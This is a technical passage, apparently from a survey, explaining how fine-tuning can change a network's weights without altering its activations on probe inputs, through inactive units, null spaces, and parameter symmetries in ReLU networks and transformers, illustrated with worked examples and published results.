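In the small network this is 2·(2 − 1) = 2, which corresponds to the two entries in the second column of $W_2$. A bias can be included as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

An inactive unit creates an unused input direction in the next layer. Its entry in that layer's input is always zero, so the weights on that entry can change without affecting the layer's output. An inactive unit can therefore hide changes in both its incoming and outgoing weights.

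The rank of $H$ cannot exceed the number of probe vectors, so a small probe set leaves additional input directions unused. With Takagi's 100 vectors per layer, at least 668 of the 768 input directions of a GPT-2 block's first feed-forward matrix were unused. Weight changes along these directions span about 2.05 million dimensions, 87% of the matrix's 2.36 million, and would not alter the layer's own output on those vectors. Many would probably alter its output on other inputs.

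### What moves the weights during training

Hidden changes are possible, but training may not produce them. Let $\delta_{kj}$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $k$ with respect to the output of unit $j$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the unit's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \sum_k \delta_{kj}\, \varphi'(z_{kj})\, h_k.$$

For ReLU, the slope $\varphi'(z)$ is zero when $z$ is negative. If a unit is inactive on all the training inputs, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is therefore zero.

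The same formula limits changes along unused input directions. The gradient is a sum of multiples of the inputs $h_k$, so it has no component along any direction perpendicular to all of them. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) derives this property for a linear layer and extends it to nonlinear networks, batches of examples and convolutional layers. Because the earlier layers are also training, a layer's inputs shift, and its total update lies in the span of all the inputs it has received during training.

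Plain gradient descent therefore cannot move the weights of a unit that is inactive on the training data, or move any weights along a direction that the training inputs never use. Any movement there must have another source:

| Source of movement | Unit inactive on all training inputs | Direction unused by all training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks the weights toward zero | shrinks the weights' component in that direction |
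| Momentum | continues movement from before the unit became inactive | none |
| Adam's per-weight rescaling | none | possible, unless the direction is a single input entry |

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the weights shrink by about 1% over 10,000 steps. Weight decay alone cannot turn (−1, 0) into (−3, 0), because it only moves weights toward zero.

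Momentum adds a fading average of past gradients to each step. With the common setting of 0.9, the weights of a unit that becomes inactive move another nine times the length of their last step before they stop. But if the unit is inactive from the start of fine-tuning and the optimizer starts fresh, there are no past gradients, so momentum doesn't move its weights.

Adam's rescaling can move weights along an unused direction. Suppose every input to a unit is a multiple of (1, 2), so (2, −1) is unused. Each gradient is also a multiple of (1, 2), but Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount. The step therefore lies roughly along (1, 1), which has a component along (2, −1). In the small network, however, the second input entry is always zero, so the gradient for the weights on that entry is exactly zero and stays zero after rescaling.

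The remaining explanation for hidden changes is that the model trained on inputs outside the probe set.

### Units inactive on old data and active on new data

This last case matters most for fine-tuning, because researchers often train the model on new data but use the base model's old data as probe inputs. A unit that is inactive on all the old inputs but active on the new ones receives ordinary gradients, so its weights can change a great deal before a comparison on the old data shows any difference.

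Suppose the second row of $W_2$ in the small network were (−1, 1). On the old probe inputs, layer 2 receives (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the unit is inactive. On a new input it receives (1, 3), and the unit outputs −1 + 3 = 2. If training on the new input pushes this output up, the row changes by a positive multiple of (1, 3):

| Row after training | Summed inputs on old data | Outputs on old data | Output on the new input |
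|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), the base weights | −1, −2, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 2.5) | −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 7 |
| (1, 7) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 22 |

After the smaller update, the unit's output on the new input has more than tripled, but the activations on the old data haven't changed. The new input overlaps with the old ones, since its first entry isn't zero, and the change is hidden only because the unit's summed inputs on the old data are still negative. The larger update makes these sums positive, so the change also appears on the old data.

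The comparison on old data correctly shows that the layer's output on that data has not changed, but fine-tuning did change the layer's weights.

### How much of a trained network's weight space is invariant

In *Flat oceans* (November 2026), Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how many directions of weight change leave a trained network's outputs the same on a fixed set of inputs. Their main network has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and classifies handwritten digits. They trained it on 60,000 images and analyzed it on 10,000 of these.

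They consider the network's final output, so they also count changes that alter a layer's activations without affecting the result. For a layer with $m$ units and $n$ inputs, the dimension of the space of invariant changes is

$$\underbrace{m(n + 1 - r)}_{\text{unused inputs}} + \underbrace{r(m - s)}_{\text{outputs without effect}} + \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{remainder}},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the layer's inputs including the constant for the bias, and $s$ is the number of independent directions in the layer's summed inputs that affect the final output on at least one image. Units that are inactive on every image belong to the second term. The remainder $\delta$ is positive when some input directions and some output directions matter on different images but never on the same one.

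After 500 passes through the training data, the invariant changes made up about 63% of the dimensions of the second layer's weight space and 91% of the third's. Unused input directions accounted for none of this invariance in the second layer and at most 15% in the third. The remainder $\delta$ accounted for 76–91% in the second layer and 32–64% in the third.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann trace nearly all of $\delta$ to what they call selective units, which are active on some images and inactive on others. A change to such a unit's weights leaves its output the same if the summed input doesn't change on images where the unit is active and stays below zero on the rest. For example, if a unit with 128 inputs and a bias is active only on images whose inputs span 40 directions, it has 129 − 40 = 89 free directions, even if the inputs from all the images together span the full 129. Selective units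 explained at least 99.8% of $\delta$ in the second layer and at least 92.7% in the third, measured once training accuracy had reached 99.9%.

Changes to selective units leave the outputs nearly constant only over a limited range, because a large enough change pushes some negative summed input above zero. Even so, for at least 90% of the invariant directions, the outputs stayed nearly constant over distances at least 100 times those for random directions.

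The percentages depend heavily on the network's size. In the second layer, the invariant share rose from 6.7% with 32 units per layer to 87.9% with 256, and fell from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five. The main network's percentages therefore cannot serve as estimates for other models.

Most of the invariance held on new images. Adding 10,000 test images to the analysis removed 3.7–5.6% of the second layer's invariant directions and 2.1–2.9% of the third's. Adding photographs of house numbers, a different kind of image, left at least 96.7% of them in place. This limits how much fine-tuning on such photographs could change the weights without affecting the network's response to the original images, at least at the start. A direction that has no effect on the new images gets no gradient from them, so any part of a plain gradient step that has no effect on the original images must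 lie in the few percent of directions that the new images removed.

Small probe sets gave much less reliable results. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann computed invariant directions from only 1,000 images, moving the weights along them at first barely changed the outputs on those images, but immediately changed the outputs on other images.

They also report some evidence that training moves weights along invariant directions. They copied a partly trained network and continued training both copies on the same data in different orders. At least 33% of the length of the weight difference between the copies lay in the invariant space of one copy, and 44% in a convolutional network. They trained both copies with Adam, which might explain part of this result. The invariant space also grew during training, so some of these weight changes may have affected the outputs when they were made.

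### GELU and gated units in transformers

Unused input directions hide weight changes in a transformer just as they do in a ReLU network. Inactive units do so only approximately, because most transformers use nonlinearities that are rarely exactly zero. GELU and SiLU, another smooth function, both approach zero for very negative inputs:

| Summed input, before and after | ReLU output | GELU output | SiLU output |
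|---|---|---|---|
| −1 → −3 | 0 → 0 | −0.159 → −0.004 | −0.269 → −0.142 |
| −3 → −9 | 0 → 0 | −0.004 → about 0 | −0.142 → −0.001 |

The change from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0) would therefore be visible on the first probe input with either function. On the third probe input, it would be nearly invisible with GELU but still noticeable with SiLU.

The gated feed-forward block described earlier is called SwiGLU when its nonlinearity is SiLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated unit and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A small SiLU factor shrinks the effect of a weight change in the other factor without removing it. If the SiLU factor is 0.001, a weight change that shifts the other factor by 1 changes the product by only 0.001.

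The share of activations that are exactly zero depends strongly on the nonlinearity. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, built a 1.03-billion-parameter model whose feed-forward parts combine a SwiGLU branch with a branch that squares the output of ReLU. After training, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00% in the SwiGLU branch. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 92.7% exact zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, a released language model that uses squared ReLU.

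These figures are averages over units and tokens, so they do not mean that 93% of the units are inactive in the sense used here. A unit can be zero on most tokens but active on a few. If a unit had an independent 93% chance of being zero on each token, its chance of being zero on all of 290 tokens would be less than one in a billion. High sparsity is better evidence for selective units than for units that are inactive on a whole probe set.

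Models without exact zeros can still have many activations that hardly matter. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the smallest activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of a model's performance. Larger models usually tolerated more removals. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that refines a whole text in repeated steps, the removable share of activations inside the feed-forward blocks ranged from about 51% to 83% depending on the task. An activation that seems negligible on one probe set may therefore matter on another.

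In hidden layers with GELU, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no clear evidence of weight changes that left the outputs exactly the same, but found large spaces of changes that left them nearly the same. When the third layer's weights moved along any of the sampled directions, the outputs stayed almost constant up to a distance of 1 and had changed noticeably by a distance of 10.

They also examined the final layers of two larger image models fine-tuned on aerial photographs. In the first feed-forward matrix of the transformer's final block, each unit had one unused input direction, because normalization makes the input entries depend on one another. Together these directions span 3,072 dimensions, or 0.13% of the matrix's weights. In the ReLU-based convolutional network, none of the tested layers had unused input directions. One layer had a selective space of 10,171 dimensions out of 2.36 million,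 which came from five channels that were only rarely active. These counts leave out other kinds of invariance, but they suggest that exact unused directions are scarce when the probe set is large.

### Null-space methods in continual learning and model editing

Some continual learning methods use these hidden directions on purpose. They train a network on several tasks in turn and try to preserve what it learned on the earlier ones. If all weight changes for a new task lie along directions that the old inputs don't use, the network's outputs on those inputs stay the same. In this literature, the weight changes that satisfy $\Delta W H = 0$ form the null space of the old inputs.

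Saha and colleagues record each layer's inputs on a sample of the old data and use a singular value decomposition to find their strongest directions. They store these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$ and remove them from every later gradient $G$:

$$G \leftarrow G - G M M^{\top}.$$

In the small network, the old inputs to layer 2 all point along (1, 0). If a new input gives a gradient row of (1, 2), the projection reduces it to (0, 2). Training can then change the weight row from (1, 0) to (1, 5), but it cannot change the first entry. If the optimizer rescales each weight's update separately, the projection has to come after the rescaling, because rescaling could move the update back into the protected directions.

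Restricting every layer in this way preserves the whole network's output on the old data. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states this as a lemma. The first layer's inputs are the data, so its outputs stay the same. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the second layer's outputs also stay the same, and so on through the network. No layer inherits a change from the layers before it, so there is no interaction between layers.

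Other kinds of invariant changes can alter the network's output when combined across layers. In a network trained on only 1,000 images, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found 6,512 invariant directions in each of two hidden layers. Changing both layers at once along these directions altered the outputs, because many of the directions preserve the final output without preserving the layer's activations. They could keep only 6,719 or 7,999 directions in total, including 10 from the output layer, depending on the order in which they chose the layers.

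The main problem in practice is that the inputs of a real layer usually have some component in every direction. Kong and colleagues call an exact null space unrealistic, so methods protect only the strong directions. Suppose the directions in $M$ account for a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs' total squared length. After projection, the update acts only on what is left, so

$$\|\Delta W H\|_F \;\le\; \|\Delta W\|_2\, \sqrt{1 - \epsilon}\; \|H\|_F.$$

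With $\epsilon$ = 0.99, the unprotected part has 1% of the squared length but 10% of the length, so a large enough update can still change the old activations considerably.

The errors can also build up over several tasks. Kong and colleagues explain that each disturbance changes the network's activations on old data, which makes the next estimate of the null space less accurate. Protecting more directions would reduce the disturbance but leave fewer directions for learning the new task.

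Model editing uses the same idea to change particular facts in a language model without affecting the rest. A popular method, AlphaEdit, restricts its edits to an approximate null space of a layer's inputs on text that represents the knowledge to preserve. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, tested it on 3,000 question-answering edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with their own method:

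| Model | Edits answered correctly | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

Ikram and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's losses to a null space that is too loosely defined. They argue that the true null space is too small for the edits, so the method must protect fewer directions, and the edits then interfere with other knowledge. The test doesn't isolate this cause, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

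A similar difficulty arises when removing knowledge from a model. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects updates away from the inputs associated with knowledge to keep, but relaxes this restriction because that knowledge overlaps with the knowledge to remove. The method lowered the model's general performance by 1.7% on one benchmark and 3.1% on another.

CrispEdit avoids the narrow null space by protecting the loss instead of the layer's activations. Ikram and colleagues prove that, up to a second-order approximation, the loss is insensitive to every weight change in the null space of a layer's inputs. The loss can also be insensitive to weight changes outside that null space, because a layer's activations can change in ways that the later layers don't pass on to the output. CrispEdit can therefore change a layer's activations on the protected text as long as the loss there barely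 changes.

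## Symmetries: different weights that compute the same function

A weight change along an unused input direction has no effect until the network receives an input with a component in that direction. A parameter symmetry, by contrast, is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function $F$ the same on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes it from a data-dependent symmetry, which preserves the output only on a given set of inputs.

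Most symmetries change the activations at one point in the network and undo the change at the next step. Parameter change and representation change can therefore both be large even though the network computes the same function.

### Reordering and rescaling units

Reordering the units of a hidden layer has no effect on the function if the next layer's weights follow the new order. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector. The symmetry replaces $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\top}$. The nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so shuffling before it or after it gives the same result:

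$$W_2P^{\top}\varphi(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\varphi(W_1x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1x).$$

In the small two-layer network, swapping the two units of layer 1 turns $W_1$ into a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and $W_2$ into one with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). On $x$ = (2, 0), $h_1$ changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but $h_2$ is still (2, 0). In both layers, the relative parameter change is 1.41 and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.

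The $d$ units in a layer can be ordered in $d!$ ways, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. For the 3,072 hidden units in a feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2, $d!$ has more than 9,000 digits.

ReLU units have a continuous symmetry as well. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. To do this in the small network with $\alpha$ = 2, we double the first row of $W_1$ and halve the first column of $W_2$:

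$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Probe input | $h_1$ before | $h_1$ after | $h_2$ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |

The relative parameter change is 0.71 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2. Layer 1's activations double, while layer 2's stay the same. CKA is still 1 for layer 1, because only one unit is active and CKA doesn't depend on overall scale. Rescaling one active unit among several would change CKA. For example, if two units have uncorrelated activations with equal variance, multiplying one of them by 10 lowers CKA to about 0.71.

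The rescaling is not exact for GELU or SiLU. A SwiGLU block still allows one exact rescaling, because $W_u h$ enters the product without passing through a nonlinearity. Multiplying a row of $W_u$ by $\alpha$ and dividing the matching column of $W_d$ by $\alpha$ leaves the block's output unchanged.

### Duplicate and cancelling units

Suppose two units have identical incoming weights. Their outputs are always equal, so the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Subtracting 0.3 from one unit's outgoing weight and adding it to the other's changes the parameters but no activations in the network.

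If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the next layer, even though the unit's own activations change. The second unit of layer 1 in the small network is an example because the second column of $W_2$ is zero, so changing its weight row from (0, 1) to (1, 1) earlier altered $h_1$ without altering $h_2$. The effects of several units can also cancel in the next layer when their outgoing weights are nonzero.

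Proofs about these symmetries often add units to a network. Fine-tuning normally keeps the number of units fixed, so this kind of symmetry applies only if the base model already has redundant units or training makes some redundant.

### Attention and the residual stream

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's vector $x$: a query $W_Qx$, a key $W_Kx$ and a value $W_Vx$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. The head then averages the values with these attention weights and multiplies the average by $W_O$. The score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is

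$$(W_Qx)^{\top}(W_Ky) = x^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,y,$$

so only the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ matters. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(A^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same. Likewise, replacing $W_V$ by $BW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OB^{-1}$ changes the values but not the head's output. Whole heads can also trade places.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per block, with 64 entries in each query and value. $A$ and $B$ therefore give each block 2 · 12 · 64² = 98,304 free dimensions, about 4% of the number of attention weights. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In these models, $A$ must commute with the rotations, which normally reduces its free dimensions from 64² to 64.

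The residual stream has a symmetry that involves the whole network. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ from the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\top}$ from the right, every stream vector $r$ becomes $Qr$, but a matrix $W$ that reads the stream still computes $WQ^{\top}Qr = Wr$. RMS normalization, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square entry, allows any $Q$ once the normalization's scaling weights have been merged into the next matrices. Layer normalization also subtracts the vector's mean, so $Q$ must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

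| Symmetry | Activations that change | First quantity that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | the layer's own, by their order | summed inputs of the next layer |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | that unit's own | summed inputs of the next layer |
| Moving outgoing weight between duplicates | none | everything |
| Changing a unit that has no outgoing weights | that unit's own | summed inputs of the next layer |
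| Query–key transformation | queries and keys | attention scores |
| Value–output transformation | values | the head's output |
| Rotating the residual stream | the stream after every block | summed inputs inside each block |

Zhao, Walters and Yu describe "hidden" symmetries in ReLU networks beyond reordering and rescaling. Some involve units that output zero on every possible input.

### The proof for two-layer linear networks

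Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that function and representation can vary independently in a two-layer linear network, $y = W_2W_1x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The product $W_2W_1$ doesn't change, so the network computes the same function. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs, the table of dot products between their hidden activations becomes

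$$K = X^{\top}W_1^{\top}\,Q^{\top}Q\,W_1X.$$

This equals the old table if $Q$ is a rotation, because then $Q^{\top}Q = I$, but other choices of $Q$ generally change it.

Suppose both weight matrices are the identity, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hidden activations are perpendicular. Now take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

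The hidden activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the second layer maps them back to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network computes the same function with a different hidden representation.

Conversely, if $W_1$ stays fixed and $W_2$ changes, the hidden activations are identical on every input, but the network computes a different function. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a model has this effect.

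Braun and colleagues went on to describe every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the squared error on a training set, assuming that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. Let $USV^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition of the best linear map from inputs to targets. The first layer always has the form

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top} + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u.$$

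The first term carries the input directions that the task needs, and $Q$ can be any matrix with independent columns. $P_i$ selects directions that occur in the data but are irrelevant to the task, and $P_u$ selects directions that never occur in the data. $\Gamma_2$ is arbitrary, and $\Gamma_1$ is nearly arbitrary, since the only constraint on it is that $W_2$ must be able to cancel any interference from the irrelevant inputs.

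With this much freedom, the hidden activations can take almost any shape. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the activations form a picture of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also moved a network at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activations soon failed, although the network's outputs never changed.

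Minimizing the sum $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$ removes this freedom. The solutions are then

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top}, \qquad K = X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X,$$

where $R$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. $R$ drops out of $K$ because $R^{\top}R = I$, so all these networks have the same table of dot products. In the example above, the sum of squared weights is 4 for the two identity matrices and 6 after the change, so minimizing it rules out the second network.

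Minimizing $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, which penalizes the size of the hidden activations instead of the first layer's weights, also gives a unique table, though usually a different one. Braun and colleagues showed that these solutions are the most robust to random noise in the weights. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data guarantees a unique table.

They tested the idea in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted label of every training image, though not the exact outputs. Using only transformations that preserve the function exactly, they could still make the table lose its relation to the task.

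### Three operations on the features of a nonlinear network

In September 2026, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They call a unit's activations across all the probe inputs a feature. If $v_j$ is the feature of unit $j$, the table of dot products is a sum over units:

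$$K = \sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}.$$

They proved that every symmetry in their catalog acts on the features through three operations or their inverses: adding a new feature, duplicating an existing one, and scaling one by a nonzero number. Adding a feature puts a new term into the sum, while duplicating or scaling one changes how much existing terms count. Scaling a feature by 3, for instance, multiplies its term by 9.

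For ReLU networks, the result splits into two parts:

$$K = \underbrace{\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{\ell}\,f_{\ell}f_{\ell}^{\top}}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \gamma'_k\,u_ku_k^{\top}}_{\text{auxiliary}}, \qquad \gamma_{\ell},\ \gamma'_k > 0.$$

ReLU can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = |z|/2 + z/2$, and the $|z|/2$ term puts a crease in the function along the boundary where the unit's summed input is zero. To find which features are essential, Theiss and colleagues group the units that share a boundary and add up their outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length of the unit's incoming weight vector (including the bias). If the total, $\beta$, is nonzero, the function has a crease there and the features of those units are essential. Every equivalent network must then have at least one unit on that boundary. If $\beta$ is zero, the creases cancel and the features are auxiliary, as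 are those of units with constant output.

Rescaling can give the terms any positive weights, so a single auxiliary feature can dominate the table without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues constructed examples of this using ReLU networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Some pairs of networks with exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated tables, and some pairs with different functions had highly correlated tables.

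The range of possible tables grows with the number of hidden units. If no probe input is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), a wide enough network can match or oppose any reference table almost perfectly, whatever function it computes. The proof guarantees this once the network has $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ more units than it needs, where $P$ is the number of probe inputs. For 100 probe inputs, that is 4,949 spare units, more than the 3,072 hidden units in a GPT-2 block. Smaller networks can still produce a wide range of tables, but the proof doesn't guarantee the full range.

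Minimizing the sum of squared weights and biases can again make the table unique. A ReLU unit's contribution to the function depends on the product $p$ of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. For a given $p$, the sum of the squared lengths is smallest, at $2p$, when the lengths are equal, which fixes the scale of essential features. Minimization also removes auxiliary features, because they add to the sum of squares without contributing to the function.

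The argument requires two conditions. First, the essential units must be able to produce the function's linear part without extra units, by dividing each boundary's total between units active on one side of it and units active on the other. Second, there must be only one such division. For ReLU, the division is unique if the matrices $\beta_q\bar w_q^{\top}$, one for each essential boundary $q$, are linearly independent, where $\bar w_q$ is the boundary's incoming weight vector (with bias) scaled to length 1. All six main XOR solutions found by gradient descent meet both conditions, so each function's minimum-norm table is the same at every width of two or more units.

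Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have cataloged every way two networks can compute the same function, and their theorems don't cover symmetries that span several layers. Fine-tuning also doesn't search for the minimum norm. Weight decay pushes the weights in that direction, but usually too slowly to get far during fine-tuning. If pre-training left the base model far from the minimum, it will usually still be far from it after fine-tuning.

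### The gradient has no component along a symmetry

The existence of equivalent weights doesn't mean that training moves toward them. The loss is constant along a continuous symmetry, so its slope in that direction is zero. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $a$, write $L(\alpha w, a/\alpha) = L(w, a)$ and differentiate with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha$ = 1:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\cdot w \;-\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot a = 0.$$

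The gradient is therefore perpendicular to $(w, -a)$, the direction of the rescaling. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this for continuous symmetries in general and show that it leads to conserved quantities. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights follow $\dot w = -\partial L/\partial w$ and $\dot a = -\partial L/\partial a$, so

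$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right) = -2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\cdot w + 2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot a = 0.$$

If the unit has a bias, it counts as one of the incoming weights.

In the small network, the first unit of layer 1 has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (1, −1), so the conserved difference is 1 − 2 = −1. Rescaling by 2 would change this to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so gradient flow from the base model can never reach the rescaled network. The same is true of any other rescaling, because a factor of $\alpha$ makes the difference $\alpha^2 - 2/\alpha^2$, which equals −1 only at $\alpha$ = 1.

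Attention has similar laws. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, show that gradient flow conserves the matrices

$$W_QW_Q^{\top} - W_KW_K^{\top} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_VW_V^{\top} - W_O^{\top}W_O$$

for each head. Residual connections don't alter the conservation laws of the block they bypass.

These laws restrict attention less than the ReLU law restricts a unit. With 64-entry queries, $A$ has 4,096 free dimensions, but the first conserved matrix is symmetric and so has only 2,080 independent entries. The symmetry directions also change as the weights change. Training could therefore follow a curved path to different queries and keys that produce the same scores, even though no single step had a component along the symmetry. This effect should be small over a short fine-tuning run.

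### Finite steps, weight decay and Adam

Real training takes finite steps. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the conserved difference by

$$\eta^2\left(\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right\|^2 - \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right\|^2\right).$$

If the bracket never exceeds 1 in size, 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 change the difference by at most 0.000001. With a learning rate of 0.01, they can change it by up to 1. Marcotte and colleagues prove a similar general bound for stochastic gradient descent that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

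Weight decay shrinks $w$ and $a$ by the same factor, so the difference between their squared lengths also shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, that difference falls by about 2% over 10,000 steps. Kunin and colleagues combined both effects in a formula, and its predictions closely matched measurements from VGG-16, an image model they trained for 100 passes through its data. However, they used a learning rate of 0.1, so their model could drift much further along its symmetries than a typical fine-tuned language model could under the same optimizer.

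Adam's per-weight rescaling is more of a problem. Take a unit with one incoming weight, $w$ = 1, and outgoing weights $a$ = (2, 1). Suppose the gradient is 3 for $w$ and (1, 1) for $a$, which satisfies the rule above because 3·1 = 1·2 + 1·1.

| Optimizer | Step, divided by $-\eta$ | Product with the symmetry direction (1, −2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1, 1) | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Adam, first step | about (1, 1, 1) | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 |

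The component of Adam's step along the symmetry is about 47% as long as the full step. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks and an attention layer, they found no conservation laws, except in a linear network with one weight per layer. Transformers are usually trained with Adam or its variants, so fine-tuning probably moves their weights along symmetries to some extent.

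### Do units keep their roles?

Reordering is a discrete symmetry, so the gradient argument doesn't apply to it, and whether units trade places during fine-tuning is an empirical question. The most direct evidence is old and comes from image models. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) fine-tuned ResNet-101, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet photos, to recognize 120 dog breeds. For each unit, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in its new activations that its old activations predicted.

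One version of the training used ordinary weight decay, and the other used a penalty that pulls the weights toward their pre-trained values. With this penalty, $R^2$ was close to 1 in the first layers and around 0.6 in the deepest layers. With ordinary weight decay, some units had already changed considerably in the first layers, and $R^2$ was quite low in the deepest layers.

A low $R^2$ can mean that units traded places, but it can also mean that a unit learned something new or that its inputs changed. To detect a trade, one would have to check whether some other unit in the fine-tuned model now matches the old unit better.

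Another result in the same paper is better evidence against reordering. Li and colleagues reattached the original ImageNet classification layer to the fine-tuned networks without retraining it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 62.6% after fine-tuning with ordinary weight decay, and to 72.0% with the penalty toward the pre-trained weights. Each weight in the old classification layer applies to a particular unit in the layer below, so if fine-tuning had thoroughly shuffled those units, accuracy would have been near chance, about 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most units must have kept their positions and much of what they represented, even with ordinary weight decay.

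Evidence from language models is less direct. Zhou's hybrid models, which combined base and fine-tuned layers, still worked to some extent, and correcting for an overall rotation between the base and fine-tuned models' hidden states made almost no difference. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, averaging the weights of two supervised models fine-tuned from the same base produced a better mathematics model. That would be hard to explain if many units had swapped places. None of these experiments tracked individual units, so they can't rule out a few swaps.

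### Fine-tuned pairs and independently trained networks

The size of the parameter change limits how many rows of a weight matrix can have been reordered. Suppose the rows all have the same length and are unrelated. If a share $s$ of them move to other positions, the relative parameter change is $\sqrt{2s}$, so a measured change of $\rho$ allows at most a share of $\rho^2/2$ to have moved. Turkoglu and colleagues measured a change of 0.218 in the weather model Aurora, which allows at most 2.4% of the rows to have moved. T-All's change of 0.6% allows at most 0.0018%, which is less than one row in a layer of 20,000 units. Nearly identical units could trade places with a smaller parameter change, but this would hardly alter the activations.

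The limit is useless for large changes. CROMA's feed-forward layers moved by 1.445, slightly more than the 1.41 expected between two unrelated matrices of equal norm, so the distance is consistent with even a complete reshuffle.

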